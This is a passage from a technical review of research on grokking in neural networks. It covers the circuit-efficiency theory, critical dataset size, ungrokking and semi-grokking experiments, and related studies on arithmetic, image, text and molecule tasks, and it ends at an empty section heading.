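To control learning speed, the simulation in "Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" makes each table's weight the product of two factors, the first of which starts at zero. The gradient on the first factor is proportional to the second, so a small second factor means slow learning. The second factor starts at 1 for the memorising table and at 0.005 for the generalising one, which makes the generalising table's first updates 200 times smaller. The simulation represents efficiency by assigning each table the norm it would need at a weight of 1.

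| Simulation | Norm of generalising table | Norm of memorising table | Learning speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions met | 1 | 2 | generalising slower | test loss falls late (grokking) |
| Efficiency reversed | 4 | 2 | generalising slower | test loss stays high |
| Speeds equal | 1 | 2 | equal | test loss falls with training loss |

In the first simulation, the generalising table had begun to gain significant weight by about step 2,500, and it then replaced the memorising one while the total norm fell. Grokking disappeared when Varma and colleagues removed either the efficiency advantage or the difference in speed. These results support the logic of the theory, but they cannot show that real networks meet its conditions, because the simulated circuits existed from the start and only their strength changed.

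### How much weight each circuit gets

The final balance between the circuits depends on how much extra norm a circuit needs to produce larger logits. The logits of a ReLU network with κ layers and no added constants follow the scaling rule from Lyu's argument, with κ as the power. To make a circuit's logits w times as large, its norm must therefore grow by a factor of $w^{1/\kappa}$. If circuit i has norm $P_i$ at a weight of 1, the quantity to minimise is

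$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\Big(\sum_i w_i C_i\Big) + \frac{\alpha}{q}\sum_i \big(w_i^{1/\kappa}P_i\big)^q$$

where q is 2 for ordinary weight decay. Theorem D.4 in the paper's appendix gives the best weights, $w_i^*$, for circuits that produce identical logits on the training set:

$$\kappa \ge q:\quad w_i^* = 0 \ \text{ for every circuit with } P_i > \min_j P_j$$

$$0 < \kappa < q:\quad w_i^* \propto P_i^{-q\kappa/(q-\kappa)}$$

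Either the most efficient circuit gets all the weight, or every circuit gets some and the more efficient ones get more. The proof relies on the circuits being interchangeable on the training data, so that moving a little weight from one to another changes only the penalty and not the training loss. When κ is below q, each additional unit of weight on a circuit adds more to the penalty than the last, so spreading the weight across circuits lowers the total penalty. When κ is above q, each additional unit adds less than the last, so the circuit with the most weight keeps gaining more.

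The simulation used κ = 1.2 and q = 2, so the exponent is 2.4/0.8 = 3. With norms of 1 and 2, the generalising circuit gets 2³ = 8 times the weight of the memorising one. For a total weight of 9, this split gives squared norms of 32 and 4, which sum to 36. Putting all the weight on the generalising circuit would give about 38.9, and putting it all on the memorising circuit about 156, so the memorising circuit never disappears completely in this simulation. In the control with reversed efficiency, the theorem gives the generalising circuit an eighth of the memorising circuit's weight, too little to correct the answers on unseen examples.

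The result is sensitive to κ. With the same two norms, the generalising circuit would get 64 times the memorising circuit's weight at κ = 1.5, more than 260,000 times at κ = 1.8, and all the weight at κ = 2 or above. By the rule that motivates κ, any ReLU network with two or more layers has a κ of at least 2, so the simulation's value of 1.2 is a convenient choice, not an estimate for a real network. Varma and colleagues do not claim to know in advance whether real networks end up with one circuit or a mixture.

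The theorem also adds up the circuits' penalties separately, which amounts to assuming that they share no weights. It describes the minimum of the loss, not how long training takes to reach it.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency is hard to define precisely. The obvious measure, the size of a circuit's logits divided by its norm, changes with the circuit's weight $w$. At κ = 1.2, this ratio is proportional to $w^{1/6}$, so it doubles when the logits become 64 times as large. If the memorising circuit in the simulation were scaled up by that factor, it would have the same ratio as the generalising circuit at a weight of 1. They therefore compare the norms of circuits scaled to produce the same average logit. This ranks the circuits in their model, but it assumes that training only scales each circuit up or down and doesn't change its form.

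### Deriving the critical dataset size

The theory also has to explain why the generalising circuit is more efficient. Varma and colleagues do this by considering what happens when one example is added to the training set.

Suppose one network is trained with weight decay on a dataset, and another is trained the same way on that dataset plus one example. The second network should not be more efficient than the first. If it were, it would fit the original dataset about as well with a smaller norm, so training on the original dataset should have produced it instead. On average, then, efficiency can only stay the same or fall as the dataset grows.

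Adding a training example affects a circuit's efficiency only if the network doesn't already answer it correctly. When the answer is already correct, the training loss hardly changes and the network can stay as it is. Otherwise, the network needs more parameter norm to correct the answer. A generalising circuit answers every new example correctly, so its efficiency stays constant as the dataset grows, while a memorising circuit gets nearly every new example wrong, so its efficiency falls.

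With only a handful of examples, memorising should be more efficient than computing the rule. Memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, and the two are equally efficient at the critical dataset size, $D_{\text{crit}}$. Well above this size, weight decay favours the generalising circuit and the network should grok, while well below it the network should keep memorising. A network that has grokked should also lose its ability to generalise if it is then trained on too small a dataset, and networks trained near the critical size may generalise only partly.

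Because $D_{\text{crit}}$ depends only on the circuits' relative efficiency, the theory predicts that it does not change with the strength of weight decay, although the time to grok may change. The experiments in Nanda's appendix do not easily fit this prediction. On addition modulo 53, networks trained on 30% of the pairs, about 840 examples, did not generalise with a weight decay of 1 but grokked with a weight decay of 5. These results are consistent with the theory if the first group would have grokked eventually, but Nanda and colleagues proposed that a small training set is so easy to memorise that only strong weight decay favours the general rule.

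The critical size must also depend on the task. Nanda's networks grokked addition modulo 113 with about 3,830 examples, but failed to generalise on addition modulo 401 with about 16,080. Unless those runs were too short, the threshold rises with the modulus. The theory does not predict how fast it rises, because it contains no formula for the norm that either circuit needs.

### Measuring efficiency against dataset size

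Varma and colleagues tested the argument about additional examples on networks that contained only one kind of circuit. They produced memorising networks by training one-layer transformers on random answers, which have no rule to learn. They produced generalising networks by training on large parts of the table for addition modulo 113 and keeping those in which more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the cosine waves of Nanda's formula. They varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random initial weights, and recorded each network's norm and the logit it gave the right answer.

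They then grouped the networks into six ranges of logit size and plotted norm against dataset size within each range. The memorising networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while the generalising networks needed about the same norm at every size. Some memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones, as the theory requires for datasets below the critical size.

This experiment directly supports the premise, but it has a few weaknesses. The generalising networks all came from large datasets, so it does not show that the generalising circuit is equally efficient near the critical size, where the comparison matters most. Efficiency also varied considerably with the starting weights. When Varma and colleagues pooled all the generalising networks, those with larger norms did not clearly have larger logits. The expected relationship appeared only among runs with the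 same starting weights and dataset size. They suspect that networks using different key frequencies differ in efficiency, in which case the critical size would vary from run to run. They also call the critical size an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

Random answers are also slightly harder to memorise than real ones. A network that has stored the sum of 3 and 50 can reuse it for 50 and 3, but random answers to the two questions usually differ. The saving is small at the relevant dataset sizes. About 15% of the stored answers are duplicates of this kind when the training set is a random 30% of the table, and about 6% when it is 12%.

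The measurements are less reliable when one network contains both circuits. Varma and colleagues attribute the part of the logits that matches cosine waves to the generalising circuit and the rest to the memorising circuit, because they do not know how networks memorise. On training examples both circuits raise the same logits, so some of the memorising circuit's contribution is counted as part of the waves. The method therefore tends to overestimate the generalising circuit and underestimate the memorising one, sometimes giving the latter a large negative logit for the right answer. It also ignores the wrong answers' logits, although the loss depends on how far the right answer's logit exceeds them. In the run described above, the memorising circuit's measured logit had fallen to about zero by step 4,000, yet test loss was still falling, probably because the network was still reducing wrong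 answers' logits on unseen examples.

With that caution, the measure changed in the expected direction. In networks that trained first on the full table and then on part of it, the ratio of the generalising logit to the memorising logit rose steadily with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude. This gradual change fits the case of the theorem in which both circuits keep some weight.

### Sparse and dense subnetworks

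Evidence for a competition also comes from a different task. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained small networks on Barak's sparse-parity task, where the answer is the product of 3 hidden bits out of 40. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and a fixed training set of 1,000 examples. All five runs grokked. The parity runs in Truong and colleagues' norm-separation preprint showed no delay in generalizing, so the task alone does not determine whether a network groks.

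Merrill and colleagues removed as many neurons as they could without changing any of the network's answers, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights. Before grokking, the network needed a large share of its neurons. Afterwards it needed only 6 in three runs and 8 in the other two. They proved that 8 neurons are enough to compute the product by recognising each of the 2³ combinations of the three bits, and found another construction that uses 6. The match suggests that the remaining neurons compute the rule in one of these ways, but they did not check this from the trained weights. A solution with 4 neurons also exists, but none of the networks found it.

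Until shortly before the jump, the neurons that would form the small group had about the same average norm as the others. Their norm then grew rapidly while the other neurons' norms slowly decayed. After the jump, the small group reproduced the whole network's answers, and the rest of the network did worse on its own than before. This fits Varma's picture of norm moving from one circuit to another. The two groups of neurons were also largely separate, as the theorem requires in order to add their penalties. But Merrill and colleagues did not measure how much norm each group needs for a given output. They think the growth in norm probably causes the jump, though they did not test this by intervening on the norm.

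### Circuits between memorising and generalising

According to Varma and colleagues, test accuracy jumps sharply only if every circuit is either quick to learn and inefficient or slow to learn and efficient. A circuit that generalised partly and took an intermediate time to learn would turn the jump into a series of steps.

Small versions of such circuits exist. When Merrill and colleagues trained transformers on addition, test accuracy before grokking was above chance and matched the share of test questions that a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the stored answer. The network had therefore learned that order does not matter before it learned to add, and Merrill and colleagues conclude that it was not strictly memorising. On division, where order matters, accuracy before grokking was close to zero.

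Davies and colleagues found another case in division. Early in training, their network learned that 0 divided by anything is 0, which briefly raised test accuracy above chance. Accuracy on the other questions then fell below chance as the network overfitted. They attribute the drop to the structure of the division table. Each answer appears only once for a given divisor, so an answer the network has already seen with that divisor is wrong for every unseen question with the same divisor.

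Varma and colleagues mention the first kind of shortcut in a footnote and treat it as a form of memorisation. This is reasonable for arithmetic, since neither shortcut answers most unseen questions. It is less likely to work for tasks such as predicting text, where a model needs many circuits for spelling, grammar and facts, with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. Efficiency is also harder to define there, because no single circuit gets all the training examples right. Varma and colleagues also list constraints on real networks, besides the norm, that their theory leaves out, including the limited capacity of a network's internal values and interference between circuits.

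### Why the generalising circuit is slow

The theory assumes, without explaining why, that the generalising circuit takes longer to learn. Nanda and colleagues had suggested that a circuit made of several parts is slow to form because each part is useful only when the others exist. At first, improving one part hardly reduces the loss, so the gradients are small, and they grow as the other parts improve. The paired weights in Varma's simulation behave the same way, but Varma and colleagues chose them to set the learning speed and did not present them as a finding about networks.

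In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) give a more specific reason for modular addition. They start from the early phase that Lyu and colleagues described, in which a network behaves like a kernel predictor, and consider predictors whose results do not depend on which symbol stands for which number, as one would expect when the symbols are arbitrary. Such a kernel predictor can fit the training set perfectly, but they prove that it cannot generalise well on modular addition without seeing at least a constant fraction of the whole table. A network in this early phase memorises because its features do not yet let it learn the rule from limited data.

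A network needs less data after leaving this phase. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that, in two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs, solutions with small weights generalise from a share of the table that shrinks as the modulus p grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the share scales as $1/p^{1/3}$, so it halves when the modulus grows eightfold. In their experiments, the network's features hardly changed until it had fitted its training set, and then changed drastically. Starting with smaller weights shortened the delay and could remove it.

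This explains why a memorising solution comes first, but not when the generalising one arrives. The proofs also measure weight size by the largest single weight, which Mohamadi and colleagues connect to the Adam optimiser, whereas Varma's definition of efficiency uses the sum of squared weights. The two measures can rank circuits differently.

Song and Ye tested the assumption about speed in real networks by comparing learning times. Their small transformers learned division faster than they could memorise random answers, and they generalised without delay, as did the simulation in which both circuits learned at equal speed. Ranking ten prime moduli by the network size at which the two learning times crossed gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which grokking began, although grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller than the crossing.

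Song and Ye also found that memorisation time depends mainly on how much of a network's capacity the training set fills. By their fitted formula, a network takes about 37 passes to memorise data that fill a tenth of its capacity and about 111 for data that fill a fifth. This explains why larger networks memorised faster. The results were inconclusive when they varied the network's depth or the scale of its starting weights, and the size of the mismatch changed with the training settings.

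Model size may affect efficiency as well as speed. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), by Yufei Huang and colleagues, reports that smaller models have a larger critical dataset size and a lower capacity to memorise. If small models were only worse at memorising, their critical dataset size should be smaller, so the generalising circuit must lose even more efficiency than the memorising one. Varma's theory has no term for model size and does not predict this.

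### The steep rise in grokking time

Varma and colleagues also leave open why grokking takes so much longer with less data, an increase they describe as faster than exponential. In their theory, the generalising circuit's efficiency advantage shrinks as the dataset approaches the critical size, and a smaller advantage might mean it replaces the memorising circuit more slowly. But they estimate that the critical size is well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had then demonstrated grokking, so the delay was already growing steeply at sizes where the generalising circuit should still have been clearly more efficient.

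A later formula for the rise does not resolve this. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), which seems to be the source of the Kataria formula that Opus and Lu cite, fitted grokking times over 297 runs and found them proportional to $D^{-2.04}$, where D is the training fraction. Doubling the data therefore makes grokking about four times as fast. By this rule, cutting the training set from 30% to 25% of the table would lengthen the wait by about 45%, but on S5, the permutation group that Power and colleagues studied, the same cut multiplied the wait by 5 to 8.

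The tasks and training settings differ, but the fit probably also understates the steepness. It excludes runs that had not grokked when training stopped, and these are likely to be the runs with the least data. A power law of this kind also predicts a finite delay for every dataset, however small, whereas the efficiency theory predicts that a network never groks below the critical size.

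## Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If memorising a small enough training set is more efficient than computing the rule, weight decay should be able to undo generalisation as well as produce it. From this idea, Varma and colleagues predicted two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. In ungrokking, a network that generalises well loses this ability when it trains further on too few examples. In semi-grokking, a network trained on a dataset near the critical size generalises late, but its test accuracy stops at a middling level. Varma and colleagues list both among their confirmed predictions. That is accurate for ungrokking, but semi-grokking is only one of two outcomes that the theory allows.

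### Forgetting with nothing new to learn

Suppose a network has learned to add by rotation and then continues training on only a small part of the addition table. Its generalising circuit still answers every remaining question correctly, so the training loss barely changes the weights. But if storing the few remaining answers takes a smaller weight norm than computing them, the weight penalty should shift the network back from the generalising circuit to the memorising one. Test accuracy should then collapse while training accuracy stays perfect.

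Neural networks often lose an old ability while learning a new one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, observed this in a transformer that had grokked arithmetic modulo one prime. When they continued training it on a different prime, it quickly learned the new task and almost immediately lost the old one.

Varma and colleagues treat ungrokking as a special case of catastrophic forgetting. Their theory makes more specific predictions about ungrokking than about catastrophic forgetting in general. Removing training examples should be enough to cause it, without adding new ones. As the reduced training set shrinks, final test accuracy should drop sharply from very high to near chance around the critical size. Final accuracy should also not depend on the strength of weight decay, because the critical size does not.

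### Cutting the training set

To test this, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113, then continued training on a subset. They used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs (3% to 12% of the table), with ten random seeds for each. Every run began this second stage with perfect accuracy on the removed pairs. On the smallest subsets, that accuracy fell to a low level while training accuracy stayed at 100%. At an intermediate subset size, accuracy on the removed pairs settled between these low levels and 100%.

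They also varied the weight decay. Final test accuracy dropped sharply from high to near zero as the subset shrank, and the curves for different weight decays almost coincided. When they compared only networks with similar weight norms, accuracy changed smoothly with subset size. The threshold is therefore probably a narrow range in which both circuits contribute, not a true discontinuity.

The networks first trained on the whole table, so they probably generalised at once and never grokked in the strict sense. This does not weaken the test, because the prediction concerns where training ends, not how the network first learned the rule. It matters more whether long training alone destroys generalisation. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's two lead authors, wrote in the comments under Varma and colleagues' online summary that the team often trained networks for much longer than they took to grok,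 and that the networks did not ungrok while the dataset stayed the same.

Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, including other modular arithmetic and combining permutations. After cutting the dataset, they trained each network for another 100,000 steps. Test accuracy fell in many cases, often to nearly zero, and on most tasks the transition point did not depend on weight decay. They do not explain the exceptions, but 100,000 steps may have been too few for the networks with the weakest weight decay to finish changing.

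### A possible boundary in weight decay

A later paper, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, seems to contradict the prediction about weight decay. It reports a sharp boundary at a weight decay of about 1, below which networks do not generalise however long they train. If that were right, the outcome would depend on the strength of weight decay even where the generalising circuit is more efficient.

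The experiment cannot establish this, because it counted a network as failing if it had not grokked within 150,000 steps. By the paper's fitted formula, a tenfold weaker weight decay makes grokking take about 4.4 times as long, so a network can easily run out of steps before it groks. Some of Varma's networks needed more than ten million steps to generalise fully. Truong and colleagues' small networks also grokked at a weight decay of 0.3. The boundary therefore more likely marks where grokking becomes too slow to finish in 150,000 steps than where it becomes impossible.

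### Whether other theories predict ungrokking

A reader of Varma and colleagues' summary objected that a confirmed prediction supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories do not make the same prediction. Shah replied that two of the four rivals he considered, which attribute grokking to the scale of the starting weights or to spikes in the loss, make no prediction about ungrokking. The other two, he argued, conflict with the team's results. If grokking is slow because good representations are hard to learn, a network that already has them should keep them. If training wanders at random among solutions that fit the data, a network should either be able to wander away from the rule, and do so even when the dataset stays the same, which the team did not see, or be unable to, and never ungrok.

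This argument works well against those two theories, but less well against theories in which weight decay selects the solution with the smallest weights, such as the one Lyu and colleagues published in the same year. The smallest solution that fits a few hundred sums need not follow the rule of addition, so under their theory a network could also stop following the rule when the dataset shrinks. Ungrokking is strong evidence that the amount of data determines which solution weight decay favours, but weaker evidence that two separate circuits compete over norm.

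The theory also predicted that a critical dataset size exists, but not its value. Varma and colleagues give no numerical estimate of it from their efficiency measurements, so the ungrokking experiment did not test whether test accuracy dropped at the right size. In the comments, Shah said that the team had tried to derive quantitative predictions and that these "fell pretty flat". Still, the experiment did test the qualitative prediction. Nothing in the smaller training set contradicts what the network has already learned, so the network could have continued to generalize, which would have refuted the theory.

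### Two possible outcomes at the critical size

Near the critical training set size, the theorem on how weight decay divides weight between circuits allows two outcomes, depending on κ, the power by which the logits grow when all the weights grow. If κ is at least 2, all the weight goes to one circuit, and the network either groks or does not. Its starting weights may determine which. If κ is below 2, the network keeps both circuits. Varma and colleagues expected this mixture to give intermediate test accuracy. The rise to that level should come late because the memorising circuit forms first.

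Varma and colleagues predict that the final network should contain either the most efficient circuit alone or a roughly equal mixture of circuits. They state that their theory does not settle which case applies, and that semi-grokking, unlike their other predictions, is "not strictly implied". Full generalisation, no generalisation and middling accuracy would all have been consistent with the prediction.

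Even when κ is below 2, a mixture may require the two circuits to be similarly efficient. If the memorising circuit needs 10% more norm than the generalising one to produce the same logits, the theorem's formula gives it about three-quarters as much weight as the generalising circuit at κ = 1.2, but only about a thirty-seventh as much at κ = 1.9.

### Two hundred runs

Varma and colleagues expected semi-grokking to be hard to find because grokking takes much longer with less data, the efficiency of both circuits varies with the starting weights, and test accuracy changes sharply with their relative efficiency. They therefore trained many networks on datasets slightly larger than their estimate of the critical size. They hoped that in a few of these networks the generalising circuit would by chance be unusually inefficient, or the memorising one unusually efficient, making the two about equal.

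The researchers used 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, with ten random seeds for each. Of the 200 runs, at least 6 clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training. One of these ended with a test accuracy of 83% after several temporary spikes, while its training loss kept fluctuating within a fixed range. The researchers do not know what causes the spikes or the fluctuations.

Many other runs stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of steps, or paused at several levels, before generalising perfectly. In one run on 1,532 pairs, which they chose for its clarity, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million steps and stayed there for another 10 million. The weight norm then dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 100%. After 32 million steps, test loss rose again for reasons they could not identify.

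They suggest that in such runs training finds a series of generalising circuits, each more efficient than the last but slower to learn. They also guess that, with more time, many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully and many runs that never generalised would have started to. This complicates their result, because the theorem describes the best division of weight once training has finished, and a network that would later generalise fully has not finished. A pause at partial test accuracy can still reflect a temporary balance between the memorising circuit and the best generalising circuit found so far, but 6 unfinished runs are weak evidence for a lasting mixture.

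A mixture also does not by itself explain middling accuracy. In the simulation that illustrates the theory, accuracy on unseen examples jumps from 0% to 100% once the generalising table has more weight than the memorising table. On the podcast AXRP (2024), Vikrant Varma said that real networks pass through intermediate accuracies because the generalising circuit is more confident on some examples than on others, and he called this a place where the theory breaks down. He was discussing ordinary grokking, but semi-grokking depends on the same variation between examples.

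### Two values for one threshold

The two experiments also give different critical sizes. A network trained from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, while one that had already learned the rule ended at the same accuracy after further training on only 800 to 1,000 pairs. Because of this mismatch, Varma and colleagues called the idea of a critical size oversimplified.

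The difference probably arises because training from random weights often finds a generalising circuit that is less efficient than the best one, and so needs a larger dataset to beat memorising. Every network that started from the rule ended with a lower training loss than one that started from random weights, which suggests that training from scratch had missed a better solution. The ungrokking runs may instead underestimate the dataset size needed, because a network that starts from the rule might keep it even where a memorising solution would be slightly better.

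Because of this gap, ungrokking experiments cannot show where a network trained from scratch will begin to generalise. Varma and colleagues still treat them as a quicker way to study the final balance between circuits. They also take them as some evidence that semi-grokking would occur on the nine other tasks, though they looked for it directly only on modular addition.

### What the theorem implies for a transformer

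The paper does not estimate κ for the transformers it studies, but the weight matrices between the input and the logits give a rough value. Information about a and b passes through four matrices (the embedding matrix, two in the attention layer and the final output matrix), plus two more if it also passes through the neurons. If the attention pattern stays fixed, doubling every weight therefore multiplies these contributions to the logits by 2⁴ or 2⁶. Both exponents are well above 2, so the theorem would put the transformer in the case where only one circuit remains, and lasting semi-grokking should not occur.

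This estimate is an inference, and the network's design could change it. Layer normalisation, which the paper does not mention, would make the logits grow more slowly with the weights and could bring κ below 2. Varma also suggested on the AXRP podcast that a network may strengthen a circuit by copying it instead of enlarging its weights, but two separate copies double both the logits and the squared norm. This corresponds to κ = 2, which again gives all the weight to one circuit.

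The measurements do not settle the question. In the comments under Varma and colleagues' summary, Shah said that the team had expected the norm and logits of real circuits to follow the power law that defines κ, but that nearly all their evidence seemed to falsify this. He added that confounding factors might explain the failure. For example, the team measured memorising circuits in networks trained on random answers, and these may differ from the memorising circuits in networks that grok.

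The theorem may also fail because it assumes that circuits interact only by adding their logits, which Varma called "completely unrealistic" on AXRP. In the networks he had examined, much of the norm came from the same weights before and after generalisation, and this overlap was far greater than chance would produce. Strengthening one circuit can then change the other, which the theorem does not account for.

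Semi-grokking is therefore best understood as a discovery that the theory prompted and then explained after the fact. It shows that networks can pause between memorising and generalising, which a theory with only two final states would not explain, but it does not show that the theorem's second case is correct. Later reviews usually miss this distinction. Barez and colleagues write that the account "predicted and confirmed ungrokking and semi-grokking", which matches the paper's abstract but omits the qualification in its section on semi-grokking. Singh and colleagues write that training below the critical size yields semi-grokking, but under the theory networks memorise below that size and semi-grok near it.

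### Changing the size of the network

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Yufei Huang and colleagues tested the theory by training one-layer transformers of different widths on addition modulo 113. They used 2,000 to 4,000 training pairs and averaged the final test accuracy over 11 random seeds. Networks of width 64 generalised almost perfectly with 3,000 pairs, while those of width 32 needed 4,000. At each width, average accuracy was middling over a range of about 1,000 pairs just below the number needed.

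They regard this range as confirmation of semi-grokking. But an average accuracy of 50% could also come from half the runs generalising fully and half not at all, which is what the theorem predicts when one circuit dominates completely. They also show a single run, with a width of 32 and 3,000 pairs, whose test accuracy paused at middling levels, so some of the effect occurs within individual networks. It is unclear without longer training whether such runs had settled. Their evidence for ungrokking is weaker still, because they use the word for networks that train from scratch on too little data and never generalise, so no network in those runs lost an ability it once had.

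Huang and colleagues' main contribution is a map of training behaviour with two boundaries. One is the critical dataset size, which falls as networks get larger, and the other is the capacity to memorise, which rises. In what they call progression, a network that cannot memorise its whole training set first learns part of it and then learns the rule, and its training and test accuracy rise together. The weight norm increases during progression and decreases during grokking. Below the critical size, a network that can memorise the whole training set does so and does not go on to learn the rule.

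According to this map, generalisation on a small dataset should improve, disappear and return as networks get larger. Huang and colleagues found this pattern with 2,600 pairs, where test accuracy was zero at widths between 24 and 40 but higher for smaller and larger networks. With 4,000 or 5,000 pairs, accuracy improved steadily as width increased. They then reasoned that a harder rule should raise the critical size without making the answers harder to store, and so make the dip deeper. With 3,000 pairs, accuracy did not fall to zero for a + b, but it did at a width of 24 for (a + b)². This is a better test than the semi-grokking one because the theory implied the direction of the change.

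However, the boundary for memorising may be in the wrong place, because Song and Ye's small networks skipped memorisation even when they had enough capacity for it.

Huang and colleagues also mixed 3,000 addition examples with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction questions that had random answers. Networks learned to add only when they were about 1,570 times larger than networks trained on addition alone. In Varma's model, the random answers would add the same norm whichever circuit handled addition, so they should not change the critical size. The result suggests that circuits interfere with each other. Huang and colleagues instead explain it by capacity, since a large network has room left over for the rule. But the number of random answers made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with a simple shortage of room.

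### Training on wrong answers

A network can also keep both a memorising and a generalising circuit without losing test accuracy. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on modular addition with some training answers randomised. In one set of runs, the networks trained on half the addition table, with 35% of those answers random. Without weight decay, they reproduced nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and also answered nearly all the test questions correctly.

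The two abilities depended on different neurons. Only some neurons had weights close to a single wave, as the rule for addition requires. When Doshi and colleagues removed the neurons that were least like waves, the networks stopped giving the wrong answers they had memorized but still answered the test questions correctly. When they removed the most wave-like neurons first, test accuracy fell and the networks still gave the memorized wrong answers. The separation is clearer than the one Varma described in transformers, perhaps because these networks are simpler.

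With enough weight decay, the networks first grokked and then stopped reproducing the wrong answers in their training data. Training accuracy fell to about 65%, while test accuracy stayed near 100%. The distribution of neurons shifted towards waves, much as the efficiency theory predicts.

However, the strength of weight decay affected the outcome here, because a rule cannot produce the wrong answers. Memorising them lowers the training loss but requires a larger norm, and the strength of weight decay determines whether the lower loss outweighs the penalty on the norm. The claim that this strength does not matter should therefore apply only when both circuits fit every training example.

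Doshi and colleagues also found a collapse that resembles ungrokking but has a different cause. With very strong weight decay, networks generalised and then lost accuracy on both the training and test sets, because their weights shrank to almost nothing. In ungrokking, the network stays accurate on its training set.

### Teaching a network with too little data

Singh and colleagues report generalisation on datasets that they consider smaller than the critical size. They used distillation, which trains a student network to match the output probabilities of a teacher network. The teacher had grokked arithmetic modulo 113 on 35% of the table, and the student had to learn arithmetic modulo 107. Networks trained only on the correct answers, with 20% of the table, did not generalise within 30,000 iterations. With distillation, they generalised quickly, with or without weight decay, and their weight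 norm rose.

The finding challenges the efficiency theory less than it seems to, because the two groups define the critical size differently. Singh and colleagues define it as the smallest dataset on which a network generalises, and they put it at about 25% of the table because their networks did not grok with less. Varma and colleagues define it as the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Twenty per cent of the table modulo 107 is about 2,290 pairs, and some of Varma's networks generalised fully on fewer than that after millions of steps. Singh's networks may therefore have had enough data to generalise but not enough training time.

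Singh and colleagues also report strong performance with only 10% of the data, or about 1,145 pairs, when a network that had already grokked one modulus learned another with distillation. That is closer to the sizes at which Varma's networks ungrokked. But with distillation, a network must store a whole set of probabilities to memorise an example, instead of a single answer, which should make memorising less efficient and so lower the critical size.

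## Grokking on images, text and molecules

Most of the experiments described so far used tasks with one exact rule. Images, film reviews and molecules have no short rule that a network could learn and apply without error, so they test whether a theory of grokking holds beyond tasks with exact rules. According to the weight-norm theory, standard starting weights are usually too small to cause grokking. In 2022, when researchers had reported grokking only on algorithmic tasks, this implied that networks should also grok ordinary tasks if they start with larger weights and train on little data.

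### Digits, reviews and molecules

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark tested this forecast in *Omnigrok* on three datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. IMDb has 50,000 film reviews, which the network had to label as positive or negative. QM9 lists the properties of small molecules, and the network had to predict how easily an electric field distorts each molecule.

| Dataset | Training examples | Starting scale | Weight decay | Result |
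|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 9 | varied | fitted quickly, generalised much later |
| IMDb | 1,000 | 6 | 1 | fitted within 100 steps, began to generalise near step 1,000 |
| QM9 | 200 | 3 | 0 | test loss dropped sharply near step 10,000 |

They chose these settings after training networks on each dataset at many fixed norms and training-set sizes and mapping the errors. On MNIST, a network with little data and an enlarged norm still fitted its training images but made more mistakes on new ones. With more data, the range of good norms widened. They could therefore use the theory to decide which way to change the settings, and the map, made on the same dataset, to decide how far. The map did not establish that a network free to change its norm would move from the bad region to the good one, but the networks did. For the full IMDb dataset and large QM9 training sets, the training and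 test losses varied with the norm in similar ways, so the theory predicted no grokking there.

The formula for the delay partly fits the timing on MNIST. For weight decays between about 0.1 and 1, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the weight decay. With much weaker decay, the networks generalised sooner than the formula implies, perhaps because training itself favours some solutions over others. On IMDb, the formula gives a delay of roughly the right size. If the critical norm is near the standard scale and weight decay removes a thousandth of every weight per step, the norm takes about 1,800 steps to fall from six times that scale, while test accuracy began to rise near step 1,000.

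### Controls and objections

The theory also requires that networks with standard starting weights do not grok on these datasets. On QM9 the comparison is clean because neither run had weight decay, and only the run with enlarged weights showed the late drop. On IMDb, the network with standard weights generalised early and hardly improved after fitting its training set. However, it also had no weight decay, so it differed from the run with enlarged weights in two settings.

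For MNIST, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark rely mainly on the map, where a network at the standard scale has low training and test errors. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) make a more direct comparison in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*. Their four-layer network, trained on 1,000 digits, generalised late when they multiplied the standard starting weights by eight, but not when they left them unchanged.

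Nobody normally enlarges the starting weights this much, and Liu, Michaud and Tegmark themselves call the procedure "a bit artificial". The experiments show that large starting weights are enough to delay generalisation, but not that a large norm causes the delay in arithmetic.

The effect is also weaker. On IMDb, test accuracy rose less sharply than on arithmetic or MNIST. The MNIST result also depended partly on the loss. The original runs used a squared-error loss, and a reviewer suspected that this caused the grokking. With the usual classification loss, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had to enlarge the weights a hundredfold and train on only 200 images. Test accuracy then rose early to 30–40%, stayed there for a long time and finally climbed to about 75%, so the network had already learned something general before the late improvement.

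They attribute the weaker effect to representations. On arithmetic, a good arrangement of the embeddings raises accuracy from chance to 100%, but on MNIST it raises accuracy only from about 95% to 100%. To check this, they blended the raw images with an ideal input in which, for example, every pixel of a 2 has the value 2. The training and test losses hardly depended on the blend. Raw pixels are evidently close to good enough, so a network can learn to recognise most digits without first finding a better representation.

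The QM9 run is the hardest to reconcile with the formula, which gives an infinite delay without weight decay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark infer some implicit regularisation, meaning that the training process itself favours certain solutions, but they do not identify it. The run supports the prediction that enlarged weights delay generalisation, but not the explanation that weight decay ends the delay.

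### A transformer on film reviews

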